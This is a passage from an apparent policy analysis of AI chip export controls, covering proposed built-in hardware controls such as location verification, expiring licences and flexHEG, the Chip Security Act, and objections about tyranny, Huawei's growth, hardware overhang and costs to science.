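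Someone could also order a powerful chip from TSMC and lie about its speed. Fabs and packaging firms therefore have to presume that the control covers any advanced logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process. They can overcome this presumption if an approved designer vouches for the chip's figures, or if an acceptable packager confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The H100 has about 80 billion. A fab can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of the process. TSMC has to follow these rules even in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over chips that foreign fabs make with American technology.

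### Whether a fixed limit freezes a rival

Anthropic expects the benefit of a fixed limit on chip performance to compound. By its figures, the performance of AI chips has doubled about every two years since 2006. At that rate, a country that could buy only chips below the limit would have half the performance available elsewhere after two years, and an eighth after six. Anthropic cites an estimate that by 2027 training could cost such a country ten times as much as it would with current chips.

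This requires the limit to stay where it is, but the January 2026 policy let companies apply to sell much faster chips to China. It also requires the rival to have nothing better of its own. Anthropic's table lists Huawei's Ascend 910C at 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 12,480, over five times that of the H20. But Anthropic says the 910C does only half as much calculation per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and that Chinese fabs have trouble making such chips in quantity. If so, Huawei is held back by its limited access to manufacturing equipment, which a limit on Nvidia's exports doesn't affect.

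Anthropic also points to Epoch AI's finding that since late 2021 American developers have increased the compute in their training runs about fivefold a year, and Chinese developers about threefold. At those rates the gap grows by two-thirds every year. But the Chinese slowdown began almost a year before the first of these chip controls, so the controls can't have started it, though they may have prolonged it.

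### Controls on equipment and memory

The October 2022 rule also required licences for chipmaking equipment bound for Chinese fabs that make processors at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, or the more advanced kinds of memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended bringing the rules into force quickly, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key machines first. Chinese buyers did hurry before the Netherlands tightened its own restrictions. Anthropic reports that China's imports of Dutch chipmaking machines nearly doubled in the first eight months of 2023, to $3.2 billion.

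In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* extended the controls on equipment and added high-bandwidth memory. The rule aims to delay advanced AI in China and impair China's own chip industry, according to a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The rule restricts memory that exceeds 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of the memory stack. A stack of 100 square millimetres reaches that limit at 200 gigabytes a second, and each of the H200's six stacks delivers about 800.

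The control on high-bandwidth memory does not apply to memory inside a finished AI chip, which falls under the chip rules instead. So when Nvidia could sell the H20 freely, Chinese buyers got high-bandwidth memory with it.

Supporters think controls on chipmaking equipment matter more over time, because a lithography machine would help China make many advanced chips, while a single imported AI chip would be obsolete in a few years. Thresholds for finished chips also lose their effect once a country can make better ones at home, and controls on equipment and memory make it harder to reach that point. Anthropic puts the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910B, the share of chips without defects, at only 20%, and expects the lack of EUV machines to keep Chinese fabs well behind.

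Whether it matters more to restrict chips or chipmaking equipment depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2027, as Anthropic thought it might, the chips that China can import now matter most, because a fab that China cannot open until 2030 would be too late to make a difference. If the race lasts 15 years, equipment matters more. Equipment controls also need more help from allies than chip controls do, since ASML, a major equipment supplier, is Dutch.

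### What a lead does to the pace of AI

None of these controls slows the leader, the United States. Under the January 2026 policy, an exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American order, and China may receive no more than half as many chips of a given model as American customers do. These conditions protect the American supply of compute without limiting it. Anthropic likewise wanted a large expansion of data centres in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the press release for the November rule, adds that the United States wants to promote American technology around the world.

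Some people think superintelligence would be fatal whoever built it. On that view, denying chips to China helps only if Chinese developers would otherwise have built it first, or if American developers use their lead to be more careful. Some supporters of denying chips argue that American developers could do so, because a developer with a secure lead can slow down without being overtaken. A developer with a three-month lead would fall into second place if it paused for six months, but one with a two-year lead could spend a year on safety and still be ahead.

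The leader would need a large lead to delay for long. By a rough calculation, if it stopped increasing its training compute while a rival's kept growing threefold a year, a rival with a third of the leader's compute would catch up in one year, and a rival with a tenth would catch up in about two. Either would catch up sooner if it improved its algorithms or copied the leader's. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could gain about six months by pausing alone, which suggests that its lead in mid-2025 was too short for a long delay.

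American companies also compete with one another, and even a long lead over China would not give Anthropic a lead over OpenAI, so the government would probably have to make all of them slow down together. The government's stated reasons for the controls make that unlikely. If the first country to build powerful AI gains a decisive advantage, as Anthropic argued, every month of delay puts that advantage at risk, and officials who imposed export controls to win the race would have to agree to a delay. The reply is right that a leader could slow down, but it gives little reason to think that one would.

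Critics also object that denying chips makes a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. China is behind, and a proposal for both sides to stop where they are would make its lag permanent. Chinese officials who have watched the United States use chip controls to stay ahead would have good reason to see the proposal as another way of doing that. The controls also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which foreign inspectors would find harder to monitor than TSMC's.

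A supporter could answer that the controls give Washington something to trade. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues uses access to chips as a reward for joining. But the American controls do not offer China such an exchange. The conditions in the January 2026 policy concern American supply, customer screening and laboratory tests of the chips, and China could not satisfy any of them by agreeing to slow its AI development.

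## The case for allowing only chips with built-in controls

An export licence controls a chip only until it ships. After that, the government has to rely on the buyer's reports or send inspectors. Supporters of built-in controls want to build the conditions of sale into the chip. Companies could then make powerful chips and sell them freely, as long as each chip could prove its location, record how much computing it had done or stop working when its permission expired.

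Supporters say that requiring built-in controls would not restrict ordinary users. A performance threshold applies equally to a chip that helps a hospital read scans and to one that trains a frontier model, whereas a built-in control could block only the training. Such controls could also make a limit on training easier to enforce, since inspectors searching for hidden clusters will miss small ones. The limit would still be a political choice. A government could use the same licensing circuit to stop smuggled chips from working in China, or to hold developers worldwide to the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations.

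Much of this technology does not exist yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use: "currently deployable", "near-term" (engineers could build the mechanism without new research), "requires R&D" (plausible, but with no working prototype), and "speculative".

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it and sends the signature back, which proves that this particular chip replied. The server times the exchange.

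Suppose a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from the server to the chip and back, or at most 5 milliseconds one way. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so if the whole route was fibre, the chip is within about 1,000 km. The real distance is usually shorter, because cables seldom run straight and the chip takes time to sign.

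A delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds would show that the chip isn't in Shenzhen. If the chip is near a border, the server has to be close to it. A circle with a radius of 1,000 km around Hanoi includes the Chinese city of Guangzhou, but a reply within 1 millisecond would put the chip within 150 km of Hanoi. Several servers can also time the same chip, which must be in the area where their circles overlap.

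Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari cites, estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari rates the software version as near-term but says a version with strong protection against tampering still needs research.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners could route a chip's replies to a location check through other computers, or disable the check. Rerouting only adds delay, so it cannot make a chip appear closer to the server as long as the secret key stays in the chip. Disabling the check is harder to answer, because inspectors would know which chip had stopped replying but not whether someone had smuggled it, broken it or left it in storage.

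Hoefer also points out that it is hard to tell from a chip's location who is using it. An American company could be using a chip in Singapore, but so could a Chinese developer who rents it. Location verification can therefore help against diversion, but not against remote access.

### Licences that expire

An operating licence is a short digital message that lets a chip run for a set time or number of operations. This allowance falls as the chip works, and at zero the owner needs another licence. To renew it, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the licensing authority. If the authority approves, it signs that number together with a new allowance. The chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits, and the random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

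Ansari describes a design by James Petrie in which thousands of small security circuits each control a piece of the chip's essential logic. When the circuits' allowance runs out, the chip stops working properly. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 is tight for a circuit that must also withstand physical attack.

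As a milder control, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed throttling any chip without a valid licence to 1% of its normal speed. The chip could still do small jobs, but a hidden cluster of 1,000 throttled H100s would need more than three years, instead of about 12 days, to perform 10²⁴ operations.

If the licence allows a set number of operations, the chip also needs a meter that its owner cannot alter. The H100 already has counters for its operations and data traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined cheat. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a proper system, and another 4 years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began at the end of 2026, the system would take effect between mid-2032 and late 2034.

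Even a perfect meter counts only one chip's work. An H100 running at half its top speed would take nearly four months to use up an allowance of 10²² operations, and a hundred of them working together would perform 10²⁴ in that time. The authority would therefore have to know which chips were working on the same model, or keep large numbers of them from working together.

### Limits on linking chips

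Chips that train one model together have to keep exchanging results, and if the links between them are slow, the chips spend most of their time waiting. The American rule of 2022 limited connection speed for this reason. A built-in limit would let a chip communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of approved chips, called a pod. One proposal would hold all communication outside the pod below 1 gigabyte a second. A university could then buy a pod for its research without reporting anything, but nobody could combine a thousand pods into a frontier training cluster.

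Limiting the speed of connections between chips would stop frontier training only if training methods stay as they are. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. The machines that trained one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier AI. Ansari found no analysis of which speed limit would stop frontier training and still allow legitimate supercomputing, and considers on-chip limits speculative. Limiting cluster size with equipment outside the chip is closer to use.

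American officials may be considering something similar. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips* summarises a Reuters report on a draft rule. Under that rule, even buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips might need a licence unless the manufacturer monitored the chips' use and kept buyers from linking them.

### Reports on what a chip computes

Cloud companies already record how many chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network traffic the work takes. Software can use this data to distinguish AI training from other work. It did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model in tests on data from a computing centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

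A chip could also produce the report itself, using a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed-off part of the processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It signs a statement about which program ran, and a regulator can check the signature without seeing the model or its training data. Nvidia's H100 has such an environment, but according to Ansari, it did not yet cover work spread over several chips, and frontier training uses thousands.

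A chip could also record the training as it happens. At intervals, it computes a short code from the model's weights and stores it. Any change to the weights would change the code. The developer later gives an inspector the saved weights and the training data. The inspector checks the weights against the codes and repeats parts of the training to see whether the results match. Researchers have not yet developed a version that is both secure and efficient.

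### The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee

The most ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or flexHEG, would combine all these functions. It puts the AI chip and a second, much smaller "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which encrypts it, counts the operations and applies whatever rules the parties have agreed on. If sensors detect someone opening the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. The design is flexible because the parties can change the rules after the sale.

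A flexHEG could also help an owner prove that a chip was not used for a secret training run. If the owner's declared jobs account for every operation the flexHEG counted, none were left over for undeclared training.

Rival states would have to trust the device. *Part III* of a series for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how they might. The states could review an open design together and make each engineer justify every choice, since people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of slipping weaknesses into two encryption standards. Alternatively, two blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. The device would contain both processors and lock itself if their outputs differed. The second processor would add cost, perhaps raising the overhead from 5% to 10%.

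Factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors thoroughly test about one in a thousand finished devices, including by taking detailed images of the chip. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 5,000 it would exceed 99%, but with 100 it would be under 10%. Sampling would protect best against a cheat who wanted to train a large model, which takes many chips. It would work much less well against someone who wanted to copy a powerful model out of the system, because one compromised device might be enough.

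The flexHEG's designers are confident that some version of it is feasible. They expect early versions to compromise on security, and think strong physical protection could take several years.

### What is ready

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud records and software that recognises AI training | Currently deployable | Cloud companies already collect the records |
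| Location from signal delay, in software | Near-term | Nvidia offers location software |
| Meters, expiring licences and throttling in the chip | Requires R&D | Chips have counters and signed firmware, but not secure enough for this use |
| Records that prove how a model was trained | Requires R&D | Early protocols |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Designs |
| Linking limits in the chip | Speculative | Proposals |
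| Training that starts only when several governments sign | Speculative | Proposals |

The mechanisms that a worldwide treaty would need most are among the least developed. In 2027, a government could realistically require location verification, which would help it keep chips out of China but would not limit training elsewhere.

### Nvidia's location software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that data centres could install to monitor their chips' temperature, power use and errors. It said its chips had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. Reuters had reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*, Nvidia confirmed the monitoring service but not the location feature. By November 2026, Nvidia was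 openly describing Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits.

The customer installs a small open-source program on each server, and the program sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. It also collects a signed report on the chip's firmware, which Nvidia can check daily against the version it expects. Nvidia offers this check on its two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on the H100 and H200. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that the United States has allowed China to buy.

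Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's optional monitoring software, cannot slow or disable a chip. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs judged that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling, because an operator with something to hide would not join.

Eastland recalls that an industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps technically infeasible. That is harder to defend now that Nvidia has made tracking a condition of sale for foreign neoclouds. Nvidia had already begun requiring companies in Southeast Asia to enrol in tracking if they wanted to become official partners, who get better access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. But Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software, and TechRadar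 reports that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for companies that ignore the new requirement. Nvidia could also drop the condition at any time, which is one reason to want a law.

### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act*, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would give the US Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the advanced chips that export controls already cover. Chips would need it before export to any foreign country, whether Britain or Malaysia. Chips sold within the United States would not need it, so the act would not restrain American developers.

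Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The Commerce Department could keep a register of each chip's location and user.

The bill also lays the groundwork for stronger controls. Within a year, the Commerce and Defense departments would have to study workload verification, protection against tampering and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works, possibly by throttling it. They would also have to estimate the costs and consider whether the new features would create security weaknesses. If the Commerce Department chose any of these controls, it would have to require them within another two years. Its annual reports to Congress would include any recommendations for looser export rules on chips with the controls. This is close to the trade that supporters of built-in controls want,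 in which chips with the controls face looser export rules, but the bill provides only for recommendations.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a page that tracks the bill. Supporters pointed to a congressional report that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips and to new criminal charges over smuggling, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By November the Senate had added the act to its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

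Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who had to approve including the act in the final defence bill. He approved it on 3 December 2026, according to Eastland's unnamed sources. Congress had not yet voted on the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The requirement seems to have become looser in the final version. Cotton's text required manufacturers to fit chips with mechanisms that verify location, whereas Eastland describes the final version as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring. The loophole for audits that Rehman found in the March draft may therefore remain.

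### Security and surveillance

Critics worry that a control built for a government would also help its enemies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares such controls to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip that gave American investigators a way to decrypt phone calls. Its backers repeatedly called it secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T revealed a major flaw. Only one commercial phone used the chip. Hoefer fears that chips that send back data would reveal where sensitive sites are and give attackers a new target.

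Some built-in controls are riskier than others. A location check only requires the chip to send a signed reply, which gives nobody a way to change what the chip does. An expiring licence is more dangerous because a failure at the licensing authority, or an attack on it, could shut down data centres in many countries at once. Several governments could share control of the authority so that no single one could switch chips off, but nobody has worked out the details, such as what happens when one of them fails to respond.

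The surveillance objection is that built-in controls could reveal sensitive information, which some governments or companies might misuse. Sastry and colleagues, who favour compute as a target for regulation, warn that monitoring could expose personal data and commercial secrets, and that an oppressive government could misuse a register of chips. Supporters reply that a regulator can check a signed statement without seeing the underlying data, and that locating a chip to within a circle hundreds of kilometres wide reveals little about its owner. This reply works well for location checks but less well for workload reports, which every large user would have to submit so that the regulator could catch a few violators. Ansari concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible.

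Governments have a similar objection, because if the US government could disable chips remotely, every country that bought them would depend on its goodwill. Some buyers might prefer weaker chips that nobody else could turn off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which many proposals take as a model, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot switch off a reactor.

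### Tampering, old chips and other makers

No protection is tamper-proof when the owner has the chip, but Ansari argues that it does not need to be. To deter companies and criminals, breaking the control only has to cost more than obeying the rule. A state with specialised laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be impractical. Ansari worries more about a state compromising the design or the factory, which would affect every chip made there. The aim should be for any tampering to leave evidence that inspectors can find, as with the seals and records that the IAEA checks.

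That standard suits a treaty better than an export control. Treaty inspectors could examine a suspicious chip, but American officials will probably never see one that smugglers have taken to China. To work against smugglers, the protection has to hold without inspection, or the chip has to stop working when its licence expires.

Chips already sold are a bigger gap. Their owners could install location software on many of them, but nobody can add a secure meter or a licensing circuit to a finished chip. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents existed at the end of 2025, enough for about 200 frontier training runs of 100,000 chips each. Supporters can answer that if the stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the chips that existed when a rule took effect would make up only about 9% of it after two years. But the old chips could still train the same models, and each year of delay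 would add more uncontrolled chips than all previous years together.

Aarne and Petrie therefore want governments to register existing AI chips and the data centres that hold them, though they think consumer graphics cards could probably be exempt. They accept that people could still get small amounts of unregistered compute, because the most powerful models need so much more.

Manufacturers outside the rule are harder to deal with. A rule that bound Nvidia and TSMC would cover most of the world's AI chips today, but Huawei could keep selling chips without controls. Aarne and Petrie want an international register of fabs, with intelligence agencies looking for secret production. This plan could work only if China agreed to controls on its own chips. Ansari warns that time is short, because governments can impose built-in controls only while a few companies in a few countries make the best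 chips. If secure meters are not in wide use until the 2030s, China may have many more advanced fabs by then.

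## The case against restricting chips

People oppose chip restrictions for different reasons. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, while some people who take the danger from AI seriously are more afraid of what governments would do with control over the world's computing. An argument against a worldwide limit may also be weak against the American controls on China, and vice versa.

### Global enforcement and the risk of tyranny

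*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by a writer who reports having played a leading role in advising the US government on chip export controls, argues that worldwide chip controls to slow AI would probably create more risk than they remove. Supporters of slowing AI often describe a choice between a large risk of extinction and a short delay in AI's benefits, but the writer objects that this comparison ignores how governments would enforce the delay. Whoever ran the controls would be very powerful, because the controls would have to be severe and so much depends on the chips. Political leaders could use that power to make their own rule permanent, which the writer thinks is more likely at a time when many democracies are weakening. The result might be worse than extinction if it locked in enough suffering.

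The danger would be smaller if inspectors could identify the few risky uses of AI chips and leave other users alone. The adviser spent many months looking for a technical way to do this without invading those users' privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. FlexHEGs are an attempt at something similar, but nobody has built a secure one. Without such devices, governments would have to rely more on human inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that governments could begin physical inspections immediately, but inspectors would need access to the data centres.

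The best reply to the charge of tyranny comes from *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. It defends Plan A, a proposal published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both countries could inspect. Alexander contributed some of the plan's text and describes the plan in *Introducing Plan A*.

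Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register with their government and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that trained AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove which code they were running. Alexander compares this with the American rules on drugs such as Xanax and Adderall, which also require factories and pharmacies to register and accept inspections. Those rules exasperate doctors and patients, but they have not produced a police state, and chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them. Alexander estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden.

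He argues that an unrestricted race would also concentrate power. If one company got far enough ahead, it or its government could control much of the economy. Plan A would make developers publish their research and hold them all to the same limit on compute, so that others could copy the leader. It forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leading one.

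Alexander's reply is a good answer to the charge of mass surveillance, since an inspector in a chip factory does not need to watch the public. It is weaker against the worry about concentrated power. Plan A would eventually put software in the chips that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time, and no drug regulator has that kind of control over pharmacies in another country. If most businesses come to depend on AI, a threat to stop it would be powerful.

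Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power without the parts that spread it. He also counts the plan's proposed ban on training new open-weight models after 2030 as a real loss of freedom. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines.

The two governments would also need to trust each other a good deal. According to *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A would cover about 99% of the world's AI compute, and many of the monitoring systems it requires do not exist yet. Both sides would have to trust the initial declarations of chips, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. Without this trust, they would probably demand more intrusive inspections.

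The objection is much weaker against export controls. The adviser thinks some of these controls are justifiable, and so are rules that make sellers check who their customers are. Alexander points out that in January 2026 the United States began requiring chip exporters to also check their customers' customers, and that hardly anyone noticed.

### Strengthening the rival's industry

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that refusing to sell chips to China strengthens Chinese chipmakers. In remarks prepared for Congress in December 2026, quoted in Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei*, he said that the restrictions can give Huawei a protected home market where it can grow, develop standards that compete with American ones and then expand abroad. Huang thinks the United States made this mistake with 5G mobile networks. He accepts that national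 security should rule out some sales and that American customers should get the best chips first.

Some American officials agree with him. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology (Phenomenal World, *Great Power Antinomies*, 2025). Developers write their software for a particular make of chip and find it expensive to switch, so sales today could keep them dependent for years.

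Nvidia stands to gain a lot from selling chips to China. Huang told investors in 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion and was effectively closed to American companies, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). His argument could still be right, and analysts who don't sell chips have raised related concerns.

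In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, worried that the January 2025 rule might lead some countries whose chip imports it capped to build modest AI industries that did not depend on Washington. Anthropic defended the rule, and the government later dropped it. The rule gave 18 countries nearly free access to advanced chips and shut out China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Most other countries, including Poland, India and Singapore, could each import only about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027 unless their companies qualified for more.

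It also expected the rule to push them towards open models. The rule restricted the weights of advanced models trained on American chips unless the developer published them, which gave developers a reason to publish. China would gain influence as the biggest contributor of open models. The government never enforced the rule, so these effects remain predictions. But the licence requirement of November 2026 has given Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand similar reasons to look elsewhere.

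Chatham House thinks frequent changes in American policy are themselves harmful because allies cannot plan around them. It advises middle powers to be careful about relying on AI technology they do not control. However, it accepts that export controls limit Chinese compute and wants to supplement them with other controls rather than abolish them.

Supporters of export controls reply that China was going to build its own chip industry anyway. Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of catching up in chip production over about ten years and accepting weaker AI models in the meantime. Beijing has also refused the dependence Lutnick hoped for. In 2025, Chinese officials told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later the country's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. By the time the United States agreed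 to sell the H200, Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips.

This does not completely refute Huang, because Beijing may have learned from the controls how easily Washington could cut off its chip supply. *Great Power Antinomies* attributes the instruction against the H20 to Chinese officials' anger at Lutnick's choice of words, in a country where people still remember the opium trade.

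A better reply is that Huawei can only benefit from a protected market if it can make enough chips to fill it. More orders would bring in money, but Huawei could not use it to buy EUV machines from ASML, which is not allowed to sell them to China. The self-reliance argument is therefore weaker when controls on chipmaking equipment accompany the controls on chips, though how much weaker is uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* lists several assumptions that might fail, including the belief that American controls will hold back Chinese chip production. Huawei announced in September 2026 that its next AI chip would be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026).

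Nvidia is doing very well without China. Its revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026 (International Business Times, *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Exit Could Hand China's AI Chip Market to Huawei*), 103% more than a year earlier (Tao and Chi, 2026, *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*). At that rate, winning all of Huang's $50 billion market would add about 11% to Nvidia's annual sales. In November Nvidia also stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it had permission to sell it, which will provide a better test of Huang's prediction about Huawei.

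Someone who wants to slow AI everywhere has good reason to worry about a larger Chinese chip industry, because a worldwide limit would later have to cover it. They have little reason to care about Nvidia's sales.

### What happens when a pause ends

Another objection is that a pause could make later progress more sudden. If developers stop training larger models while fabs keep making chips, computing power not yet used for training builds up. This is called a hardware overhang, and developers can use it all at once when the pause ends.

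The world's stock of AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If it kept growing at that rate through a three-year pause in training, it would end up about 36 times as large. A developer that had used 1% of the stock for its biggest training run before the pause could use 1% again afterward and train with about 36 times as much compute. Without the pause, it would have reached the same scale in the same time but built several models of intermediate size on the way. Researchers could have found problems in those models while they were still manageable. Opponents of a pause think this experience is worth more than the extra time.

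If a limit on chip production lets fabs only replace broken chips, the stock will be no larger after three years, but methods will still improve. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers find a way each year to get the same result with a third of the compute. After three years, the same chips could do what once took 27 times as many. If developers may keep training, they will use each improvement as it comes, so better methods will cause no sudden jump. If a treaty also stops them from training larger models, the improvements will accumulate, and ending the treaty could cause a 27-fold jump in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If the stock of chips had also been growing, the jump would be about 970-fold.

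These figures are probably too high. A pause would reduce the demand for new chips, and researchers would find fewer improvements if they could not test their ideas in large training runs.

Governments could also lift a limit gradually. Under Plan A, the United States and China would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities in steps in the early 2030s, stop mid-decade at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans, and spend about ten years using those systems to work on safety. The plan depends on the agreement lasting that long. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely survived two years, although the American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons lasted for decades. If a treaty collapsed, each side would have a strong incentive to use all its chips immediately.

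Better methods also make a limit harder to enforce. Alexander warns that training an AI that now takes a city-sized data centre might one day take only the hardware of a university laboratory, so a few hidden machines could defeat the agreement. Governments could also restrict research, as the treaty by Scher and colleagues would. But *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, which considers hardware limits the least harmful to individual rights, warns that restricting software or publications would require extensive surveillance of engineers and researchers. The longer a pause lasts, the more it may need the kind of enforcement that makes people fear tyranny. Alexander's answer is to avoid a very long pause and finish the work within a few decades.

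Export controls don't create an overhang in the United States, because American developers keep training models. China could develop a smaller overhang if its developers improved their methods while short of chips and the United States then relaxed the controls.

### The cost to medicine, science and business

AI chips have many uses, and the adviser argues that this makes them unlike uranium. In large quantities, uranium has two main uses, making bombs and generating electricity. Inspectors can make sure a country uses its uranium only for electricity without checking what anyone does with the power. But the same AI chip can train a dangerous model or do routine work for a hospital or a business. A limit on chips raises costs for all these users, and inspectors may have to look at a user's work to tell whether it is routine or dangerous.

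Alexander guesses that Plan A's registration and inspection rules would raise chip prices by "a few percent", but admits he doesn't know. A 3% increase on Nvidia's sales in the quarter it reported in November 2026 would be about $3.5 billion. By Alexander's figures, the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, so a 3% increase would undo about one month of that decline.

A supply cap would cost far more than the paperwork, because buyers would compete for a fixed number of chips as demand rose. If the stock of compute would otherwise grow 3.3-fold in a year, a year-long freeze would leave the world with less than a third of the compute it would have had. Universities and hospitals would have to bid against companies such as Google and Microsoft.

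Slowing AI also delays discoveries. Alexander supports slowing it, but he thinks holding back technology has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make. Advanced AI might help prevent pandemics or nuclear war, so a longer delay reduces the risk from AI but leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer. He thinks that after some decades, further delay would do more harm than good.

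Supporters of a limit reply that it would not affect most current uses of AI. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let existing AI services continue and allow exceptions for medical technology. But exceptions work best for uses that people already know about. A research team with a new idea would have to persuade a regulator before it could show that the idea worked.

Ordinary computers would mostly escape regulation. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, governments might have to limit production or require chips that cannot train AI. Such chips would be hard to design because video games and AI use much of the same arithmetic. The rules could also affect hobbyists,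 who often buy old data-centre equipment once it becomes cheap.

Export controls put most of this cost on the country that cannot buy the chips. A Chinese hospital may pay more for computing, while an American one may pay slightly less because Chinese buyers are no longer bidding against it.

### If the controls worked perfectly

Better enforcement can't answer two of the objections to restricting chips, and evidence of smuggling doesn't support them. Even if nobody could smuggle a chip, hide a data centre or find a loophole, universities would still pay more for computing. The fear of tyranny would be greater, because a government with complete control over AI chips would have more power to abuse.

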